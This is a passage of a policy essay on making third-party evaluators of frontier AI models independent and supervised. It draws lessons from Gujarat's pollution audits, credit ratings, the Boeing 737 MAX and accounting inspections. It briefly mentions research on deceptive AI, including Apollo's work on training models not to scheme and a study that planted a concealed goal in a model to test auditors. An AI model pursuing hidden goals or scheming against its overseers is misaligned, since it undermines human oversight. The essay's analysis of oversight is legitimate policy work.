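| Consulting sales | Tarn hopes to sell Marlow help with the faults it finds | No |
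| Equity | A tester's Marlow shares would lose value if Petrel failed | No |
| Staff movement | A tester hopes to work at Marlow, or is judging former colleagues | No |
| Access | Marlow could give Tarn less time or a more restricted version next year | No |
| Shared funders | One of Tarn's donors owns part of Marlow | Only if Tarn no longer needs the donor |

Access matters more to evaluators in AI than in most other fields. An accountant who loses one client can audit another company, but only a few developers have frontier models, and an evaluator they shut out has little to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator may therefore soften a report to keep its access, even if the developer isn't paying it.

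Shared funders are the hardest of these influences to see from outside. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety groups. A donor who also invests in an AI developer may never try to influence a grantee, but readers of an evaluation cannot judge whether that is so unless the evaluator names its donors and their holdings.

### The Gujarat experiment

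The best evidence on how to reduce these pressures comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it, and the auditor reported to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested an alternative over two years. Their sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. They moved 233 of these, chosen at random, to a new system, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds impact evaluations. The new system had four parts:

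1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the cost of taking proper measurements and left a small profit.
3. An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These repeat tests are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors could earn a bonus for accurate reports.

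Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59 percent actually did. Their false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Honest reports probably had this effect because Gujarat's regulator punished extreme violations. A regulator that filed the reports unread, as the agency did with Petrel's certificate, could not expect the same result.

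Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that paid them. Gujarat could therefore get more truthful reports by changing the terms on which its existing auditors worked, without having to find more honest people.

#### Why the experiment cannot isolate one component

Duflo and colleagues compared only two of the 16 possible combinations of the four components with the old system, one in the first year and another in the second, when they added the bonus. Back-checks alone might have produced most of the improvement, or random assignment might have done little without them. The flat fee was also higher than the usual market price, so auditors may have done better work partly because they could afford to. Comparing the two years gives some indication of what the bonus added, but by the second year auditors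 also had a year's experience of back-checks.

The experiment supports the whole package, so a government that copied only the assignment and the central fee should not expect an 80 percent improvement. The back-checks would also be harder to copy in AI, because the answers are harder to check. A second inspector can measure a chimney again within weeks and get a comparable number, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model gave meaningful help with a weapon.

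### Credit ratings, exhaust tests and a dam

Evidence from credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came mainly in bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had weaker credit.

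S&P chose when to switch, and the economy was changing at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would give. But the comparison with Moody's accounts for anything that affected both agencies equally, and the pattern among bonds is what one would expect if fees were the cause.

Vehicle testing suggests that inspectors are more lenient when they compete for customers. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a regulated price, so they cannot compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed cars more often, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The study is observational, and garages in areas with many garages may serve different drivers. Still, a developer who wants a favourable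 report is in a similar position to a driver who wants a pass. Licensing several IVOs, as the FRONTIER Act would, could therefore make evaluators more lenient if developers choose among them.

Pierce and Snyder's *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008) followed inspectors who worked at more than one garage. Their pass rates shifted towards the norm of whichever garage they were working in. As in Gujarat, the same people gave different results under different employers, which is a reason to doubt that hiring people of good character is enough.

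On 25 January 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which declared the dam stable in 2018. The subsidiary's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for one way the dam could fail. A dam with a factor of 1.0 is only just strong enough to stand, and specialists had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018, one of the engineers wrote in an email that the dam would probably not pass and that he expected Vale to press them to sign anyway.

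Another firm, Tractebel, declined to certify the dam that year, and Vale had TÜV SÜD sign instead, according to the state prosecutors who charged 16 people in 2020. The defendants deny the charges. The case shows how an owner who can replace an evaluator can get around an honest refusal, particularly if the regulator never hears about the refusal. One case cannot show how often this happens, and people studied this certificate only because the dam fell.

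### What AI evaluators accept from developers

AI evaluators have been better at avoiding dependence on developers for money than for access. METR refuses AI companies' money, but it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed these terms, so readers could at least allow for them. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded and charges no fees, but it too has relied on developers agreeing to give it access to models before release.

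Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has both criticized developers and done research with them. In May 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. This is some evidence that an evaluator can report unfavorable findings without losing access. Later that year Apollo published research with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. Such work is valuable, but an evaluator that helps develop a safety method may later have to judge a model trained with it.

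#### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of them, compared with about 2 percent for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

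In January 2025 Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

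Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a different set of problems and a different version of the model. The funding still harmed the benchmark, because outsiders could not rule out a worse explanation than these. A written ban on training, a hidden set of problems and disclosure from the start would have taken little money or effort.

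#### What has changed since

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators now have a written standard, AEF-1, which requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. When Epoch publishes FrontierMath results, it states which problems OpenAI can see. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues do not welcome this arrangement or its speed. They report that disputes over publishing findings have already arisen, and argue that evaluators who work on a developer's terms will end up answering the developer's questions.

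Anthropic's proposal for federal law is stricter in one respect than its current practice. According to a July 2026 analysis of SB 813 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the proposal would bar an evaluator from having a financial interest in the developer and would leave the evaluator largely free to publish concerns, except for confidential details. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture also sells services built on Claude. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. This arrangement seems unlikely to meet the rule against significant commercial ties in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

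### What four legislative texts require

The federal FRONTIER Act, a Virginia bill and two new California laws all require independence, but they define it differently. The table is based on the final texts of California's SB 813 (from GovBuddy, a bill-tracking website) and AB 1405 (from CalMatters), the federal bill from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) as introduced.

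| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act | Virginia SB 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The client | The client | The developer | No rule, so presumably the client |
| Pay | Market rates, never tied to the result | "Reasonable compensation" | Yearly auditor: never tied to the result. IVO: left to regulation | Left to regulation, with disclosure of funding |
| Financial interests | The agency considers how the IVO manages them | Barred if likely to impair independence | Yearly auditor: none in either direction. IVO: must show independence from the AI industry | IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
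| Judging one's own work | No specific rule | Barred | Left to regulation | Left to regulation |
| Staff movement | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for the client's former staff | Left to regulation | No specific rule for evaluators |
| Protection from dismissal | None | None | None | None |

AB 1405 has the most detailed rules. If one of Marlow's engineers had helped to build Petrel's filter, then for 12 months Tarn could not hire her and put her on an audit of that filter. Tarn also could not audit a filter it had designed. The Act does not specifically ban other consulting. If Tarn ran security training for Marlow's staff, the question would be whether that business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" its judgment. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

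An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit, but legislators removed the ban. Under the final text, a tester could sign Marlow's report on Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. A tester who plans to apply after the audit has the same reason to please Marlow as one who applies during it.

The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) was stricter with the state's advisers than with evaluators. Members of the council that would help license IVOs would have been unpaid, barred from owning shares in AI companies, and barred from working for an AI company or an IVO for a year after leaving. A February version still had these rules, but the legislature later reduced the plan to a study.

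Read literally, a requirement of "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" would be hard for a specialist evaluator to meet, because nearly all of its income may come from AI developers, even if no single client matters much. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), as introduced, goes further by requiring independence from the AI "community", which could exclude university researchers. The bill also gives the developer of a verified model a presumption against liability for injuries from the risks that the IVO verified. This presumption makes a favourable verdict more valuable to developers, so a state that offers one needs stronger protection against evaluators who sell leniency.

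Under the federal bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how independent the IVOs are and recommend changes, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. But none of the four texts changes who chooses the evaluator, although the evidence from Gujarat, New York and Brumadinho suggests changing that first.

### What each remedy costs and how good the evidence is

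#### Public assignment

Having an agency assign the evaluator has the best evidence, although that evidence is for the Gujarat package as a whole. Its main drawback is a poorer match between evaluator and model, because an agency may know less than the developer about who can test a new kind of system. It also lets officials favour firms they like.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest a procedure that would limit both problems. Evaluators submit plans, a committee rejects evaluators that lack the necessary skills or security, and appointments then go to the remaining evaluators by rotation or competition. A developer may object to an evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but may not choose a replacement. The committee members should serve fixed terms and disclose their own interests, since anyone who wants to influence evaluations will now try to influence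 the committee.

#### Pooled fees

If developers paid evaluators through a shared pool, an evaluator's income would not depend on payments from a single developer. If eight developers each needed two assessments a year, each costing $1 million, the pool would need $16 million a year plus administrative costs. That is a small amount for those companies but more than CAISI's current appropriation. Congress would have to make the payments compulsory so that a developer could not leave the pool after a bad report.

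The precedents for such a pool are less exact than supporters suggest. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US accounting oversight board, which collects compulsory fees from listed companies. Those fees pay for supervising auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer model, because it can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues belong to evaluation organisations that might receive money from the pool, though their proposal would give evaluators no part in governing it.

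Pooling fees would still leave the evaluator dependent on the industry as a whole. If all eight developers thought the evaluations too harsh, they could lobby together for a smaller fee. A multi-year budget approved by a public body would reduce that risk.

#### Rotation

Gujarat already required plants to change auditors after three years, and its audits were still badly inaccurate. Rotating auditors does little if the client chooses each replacement. Rotation is also burdensome in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that new evaluators must learn each developer's systems from the start, and that rotation requires a large enough pool of evaluators.

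US law requires the lead partner on a company audit to be replaced after five years, but the audit firm can stay. An AI scheme could replace the lead assessor in the same way, perhaps after two or three years, since AI changes faster than accounting. This would weaken personal loyalties without losing everything the firm had learned.

#### Consulting bans

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The statistical evidence for the ban is weaker than the Enron case suggests. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

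Even so, a ban limited to the companies an evaluator assesses is probably worth having. The evaluator could still advise other developers, so the lost income should be tolerable. The drafter has to allow useful feedback, because AB 1405 requires an auditor's report to describe possible remedies where appropriate. The ban should therefore let Tarn explain how Marlow could fix the filter but prevent it from selling Marlow the repair.

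#### Cooling-off periods

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, studied credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, these analysts rated their future employers higher than other agencies did, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies. A one-year ban on joining a client therefore addresses a real problem and need not cover other employers.

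The waiting period makes recruitment harder, because a young researcher may refuse a job at Tarn if it closes off the best-paid employers in the field. The hope of a better job can also improve someone's work, if employers hire people for being accurate. A rule that covered only the developers a person had assessed in the past year would leave most of those jobs open. Tarn could use money from the pool to pay the person's salary during the wait.

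#### Protection from dismissal

The evidence comes mainly from cases like Brumadinho, and nobody appears to have tested the remedy in an experiment. One possible design is that of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and that separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends. The trust still depends on Meta for further money, so the company could let the whole board run out of money without dismissing anyone.

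Strong protection against removal may leave a developer with an incompetent evaluator. A less restrictive rule would let the developer end the contract but require it to tell the agency why and allow the evaluator to respond. US public companies must already announce a change of auditor within four business days, disclose certain disagreements and ask the former auditor whether it accepts their account. For AI, the new evaluator should also receive the old one's unfinished findings. If Brazil's regulator had received such a notice from Vale and Tractebel, it would have had a reason to examine the dam before anyone else certified it.

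### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

Critics of strict independence rules point out that few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and that many of those who can have worked for a developer or own shares in one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls a blanket exclusion of anyone with past connections impractical and undesirable. If the rules allowed only people with no inside experience of frontier models, evaluators would be independent but easy to fool.

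The objection about the supply of experts is sound only against rules on equity, past jobs and future jobs, which shrink that supply. Three other measures exclude nobody: assigning evaluators, paying them from a pool and protecting them from dismissal. Gujarat's auditors were largely the same people before and after the change. A drafter can therefore adopt these three measures in full and be more selective about the rules on equity and jobs.

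Suppose 80 people in the country could run Petrel's biology test. Twenty own Marlow shares, 30 own shares in its rivals, and 30 own neither. Barring everyone with a stake in any developer would leave 30 people for the whole industry. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a milder rule that bars the lead auditor from holding direct equity in the company under audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose their holdings. That would leave 60 people eligible to lead Petrel's audit.

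Under the milder rule, someone with a large stake in Osier could lead the audit of Petrel just by disclosing that stake. That person would gain if Petrel failed, and due process may forbid a state to rely on such a decision-maker. It would be better to require that audit leaders have no stake in any developer, and to let the other 50 experts advise them. The scheme could still find enough leaders, since 30 people qualify and perhaps ten audits would run at once.

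Advisers with shares in Marlow can explain how its filter works or suggest ways around it, since the leader can test whether a suggestion works. They should not decide whether a half-refusal counts as a refusal, because that judgment is harder to verify and a small change in it could determine whether Petrel passes.

Selling the shares can be impractical. Many developers are private companies whose staff can sell only at certain times, so an expert who left Marlow last year may be unable to sell. A requirement to stand aside from Marlow's audits takes effect immediately and costs her nothing.

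Exemptions should also expire. A regulator could accept a former Marlow employee as a leader in the first year because nobody else was available, publish the reason, and refuse to renew the exemption once other people had been trained. Without an expiry date, evaluators would have little incentive to train anyone, and the shortage that justified the exemption would continue.

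## Supervising the evaluators

Even an evaluator that no developer chose or paid can be wrong, so a public authority needs a way to find and correct its mistakes. *Consumers' Research* lets a federal agency routinely approve private findings if it has the legal power to reject them. But to use that power, an official has to learn that a finding is doubtful, get the evidence, find someone who understands it, and be willing to hold up a company's product.

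Suppose the agency in the Petrel story could reject Tarn's certificate, which states that Petrel refused 96 percent of the dangerous questions and passed. Unless the certificate also mentions the 12 half-refusals, the agency's official has no reason to ask about them and will sign.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically in certain conditions. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

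The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while the company pays them. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

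Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities examined the arrangement after the crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated unit and 45 in the FAA office that supervised it, only 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated that too.

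#### What the FAA's staff did not know

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns. In March 2016, its managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and had more power to move the plane's tail surface. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. According to the House committee, the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. However, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that FAA test pilots knew of the change and that Boeing mentioned it in briefings but played down its importance.

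Several of Boeing's delegates knew more about MCAS than the FAA did. In 2013 one agreed to a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training. Four knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

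Boeing's procedures also discouraged such reports. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that a delegate with a question first had to try to resolve it inside Boeing's unit. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the delegates who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

#### What the inquiries concluded

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. An AI agency that reviews only the issues an evaluator flags would have the same weakness.

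The international experts thought that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. They believed FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This claim is counterfactual but plausible, since the FAA would have had a chance to question the reliance on a single sensor.

More engineers might not have been enough. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions, including the 787's lightning protection. The penalties were also small. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 enforcement cases and investigations, mostly over its failure to correct known problems. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion.

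Boeing's delegates worked for the company they were checking, so an outside AI evaluator should be more independent. The FAA's lack of information is a closer parallel to AI evaluation. A developer could change a model after the evaluator has described it to the agency, just as Boeing changed MCAS, and the agency would not know the description was out of date.

#### What Congress changed in 2020

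For years Congress pushed the FAA to delegate more. In 2018 it passed a law requiring the agency to make full use of delegation, even though an audit by the Department of Transportation OIG (2015) had found that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model for supervising delegates. Congress reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which deleted an instruction to "delegate fully", according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

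The Act also made it unlawful to put undue pressure on a delegate or to give delegates conflicting work, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). A manager who breaks this rule can face a civil penalty. The FAA must now authorise each delegate and appoint safety advisors who deal with the delegates directly. Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification* reported a ban on delegating the approval of key safety features. However, the FAA may delegate this approval once it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

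An AI statute could copy most of this. It could let an evaluator's staff contact the agency without their employer's permission, and require the developer to report any change to a model after testing. It could also bar the agency from delegating any question it has not yet examined. Adopting such rules takes time. The inspector general's page on its 2021 audit lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as still open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

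### Hospital accreditation

The FAA had the power to stop the MAX but did not know enough to use it. The agency that runs Medicare had the opposite problem with hospitals, since it knew enough to act but lacked the power. A hospital can qualify for Medicare payments by passing an inspection from either a private accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, or a state agency. State inspectors also revisit a sample of accredited hospitals to check the accreditors' work.

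The Government Accountability Office (2004), in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*, examined 500 of these repeat inspections. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123 of those hospitals (78 percent). The Medicare agency could do little about this because Congress had written the Joint Commission's special status into the statute. Congress removed that status in 2008. An AI law that names one evaluator would similarly limit what the regulator could do about that evaluator's failures.

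The evidence on patient outcomes is less clear. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies reviewed, using the records of 4.2 million patients. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-reviewed hospitals, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Readmission rates were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, 22.4 percent against 23.2 percent.

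The study compares private hospital inspectors with public ones and finds little difference. It doesn't show that inspection has no effect, because every hospital in it was inspected. It is also observational, so differences between the hospitals could hide a real benefit or create the appearance of one.

Pellegrini (2019), replying in a surgeons' magazine, argued that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. He cited 170 statistical articles on accreditation or certification, 79 percent of them favourable. A later review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five did not. These counts favour accreditation, but they weight weak and strong studies equally, and journals may be more likely to publish positive results.

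*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) comes closer to isolating the effect of an inspector's presence. It compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during surprise inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Of those admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, against 7.21 percent at other times. The difference was small and soon disappeared, which suggests that staff were more careful while inspectors were present. An AI supervisor should therefore prefer records of ordinary evaluations to a demonstration that the evaluator knows about in advance.

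### Inspections of company auditors

The best evidence that supervision improves private judgments comes from accounting. Until 2003, US accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work. After the Enron scandal, Congress gave the job to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Every year, its inspectors visit each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and they visit smaller firms at least every three years. They choose audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion.

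Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's at the time, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is good evidence but not conclusive.

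In the United States, the PCAOB examined 309 audits of companies' financial controls in 2010 and found that the auditor lacked enough evidence in 46 of them, or 15 percent. The share rose to 22 percent the next year. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that audit firms with more of these deficiencies later became more likely to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts were wrong. These firms also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work.

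*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studies the effect of auditor inspections, which reached different companies at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under the new inspection regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Despite inspection, the PCAOB still found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits it examined in 2024, and in 20 percent of those by the four largest firms. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, found that firms tend to move towards doing just enough work to avoid a finding. AI evaluators may do the same, so the agency should raise its minimum standard as testing methods improve.

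Financial auditors are easier to supervise than AI evaluators because an inspector can compare an audit file with detailed standards, while AI evaluation has few settled standards. An AI agency could still begin with similar checks, such as whether the transcripts support the reported score and whether the evaluator tested the version now on sale.

### The supervisor's work

Supervision begins with the licence, in which the agency should define the work covered and set an expiry date. The FAA, for example, renewed Boeing's delegation for three years in May 2025. The agency can also test applicants on a model with a known fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that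 access failed.

The agency can send the same faulty model to every licensed evaluator each year. If four find the fault and Tarn does not, the agency has a reason to inspect Tarn. Comparing evaluators' ordinary pass rates is less informative, because one evaluator may have assessed safer models.

The FAA recently made a comparison of this kind with Boeing. After the MAX crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each new MAX needs before delivery, and it later did the same for the 787. From 29 September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued these certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). An eight-month review found that their results were comparable, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, and the FAA let Boeing issue all of the certificates again in July 2026. Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs, so the comparison does not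 show how they would behave unobserved. It also covered only the certification of individual planes, not of designs.

#### The odds of catching a false report

The pollution regulator in Gujarat got more truthful audits from a package of reforms that included back-checks. How many reports should an AI agency check? Suppose it picks a share *p* of reports at random, and an evaluator has filed *k* false ones. Each false report escapes selection with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

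1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With five false reports, checking 10 percent gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Checking 20 percent gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent.

The formula assumes that a back-check always detects a false report. But some false reports about AI models will look like honest differences of opinion. If back-checks detect only half of the false reports they cover, *p* is effectively halved, and the two results fall to 23 and 41 percent.

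Frontier AI has so few evaluations that sampling whole reports makes little sense. Eight developers with two assessments a year would produce 16 reports, so a 10 percent sample would contain only one or two. Checking part of every report would be better. If the agency rescored a random 40 of Petrel's 400 answers to dangerous questions, it would have about a 72 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 12 half-refusals (1 − 0.9¹²). One person could read 40 short answers in an afternoon. A single answer that names a textbook chapter would justify asking for the rest.

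Rescoring can't show whether Tarn chose weak questions or gave up too early. The agency has to run some of its own tests, without the developer's help, to find that out. A Senate Commerce Committee staff report found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, even while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

The supervisor must also keep secret which reports it will check. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. Its staff had improved the files before the inspectors arrived.

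#### The penalty that makes cheating unprofitable

A false report is unprofitable on average if the expected penalty exceeds the evaluator's gain. If *g* is the gain, *F* the penalty, and *p* the probability of incurring it, then *p* × *F* must exceed *g*, so the penalty must exceed *g*/*p*. Suppose a false pass would let Tarn keep its $1 million contract with Marlow.

| Share of reports checked | Chance of catching one or more of five | Penalty needed per false report | Chance if checks miss half | Penalty if checks miss half |
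|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | Over $10 million | 23% | Over $20 million |
| 20% | 67% | Over $5 million | 41% | Over $10 million |
| 50% | 97% | Over $2 million | 76% | Over $4 million |

A small evaluator could not pay $10 million, so a fine of that size would deter it no more than a fine equal to everything it owns. Losing its licence may cost it more, but it can lose the licence only once, however many false reports it files. If Tarn planned five false reports, worth $5 million in all, and the agency checked 10 percent of reports, the agency would have a 41 percent chance of catching at least one. The licence would then have to be worth more than $12.2 million to deter Tarn ($5 million ÷ 0.41). Checking more reports therefore deters small evaluators better than raising the maximum fine.

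The developer may have much more to gain from a false pass than the evaluator. If Petrel earns $2 million a day, releasing it two months early is worth about $120 million to Marlow. Marlow could therefore offer Tarn more than any penalty Tarn could pay. The agency also needs the power to suspend approval of the model and to penalise a developer that knowingly helped obtain a false report.

If an honest mistake could bring a ruinous penalty, an evaluator may refuse difficult cases or fail every doubtful model. The largest penalties should therefore be for fabrication and concealment, while ordinary errors should lead to retesting, closer inspection or a narrower licence.

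#### Suspending an evaluator without stopping the market

An agency will hesitate to suspend an evaluator if nobody else can do the work. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, which left four large firms to audit most big companies. In 2005, prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, partly because they feared losing another large firm.

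The FAA could take over issuing certificates from Boeing because it had its own inspectors who could do it. An AI agency needs a similar reserve. It could keep a small public testing team, pay a second evaluator to be available, and require every evaluator to keep its files in a form a successor can use. The law should also settle what happens to existing approvals. If the agency suspended Tarn for a faulty biology test, it could let models that Tarn had passed stay on sale for 60 days while someone else repeated the test, unless there were signs of immediate danger.

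### What public bodies can do now

None of the main public AI bodies yet supervises private evaluators of frontier models on the scale at which the PCAOB supervises auditors. The British and EU figures in the table are the bodies' own, from 2025.

| Body | Staff and money | Access to models | Power over private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $15 million a year | By agreement with developers | None yet; the House draft would let it license them |
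| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | None |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff, many of them on other work | The Commission can demand it, with fines for refusal | Can appoint outside experts and, for some systems, entrust work to notified bodies |
| California Government Operations Agency | No supervision programme in operation yet | Mainly through what IVOs report | Will be able to designate IVOs and suspend or end a designation |

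If each employee cost $250,000 a year, CAISI's $15 million budget would pay for 60 people and leave nothing for computing. By comparison, the PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million. CAISI could not afford to repeat all 16 assessments, but rescoring part of each one at $50,000 apiece would cost only $800,000 in total.

The UK institute has the deepest technical experience of the four, but a developer can refuse to deal with it. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Its problem is more likely to be a shortage of staff, since it also promotes the use of AI and prepares guidance for the rest of the Act.

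California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator McNerney's office, and the agency then has a year to write its rules. The agency usually runs the state's own administration, including personnel, procurement and information technology. It will have to hire or borrow people who can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. Until it does, it can check evaluators' paperwork and finances but will have trouble questioning their results.

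### Whether competition raises or lowers standards

Hadfield and Clark expect rival private regulators to expose one another's cheating. But New York's garages passed more cars where they had more competitors, which suggests that competition can encourage cheating instead. Credit ratings provide a test of both views.

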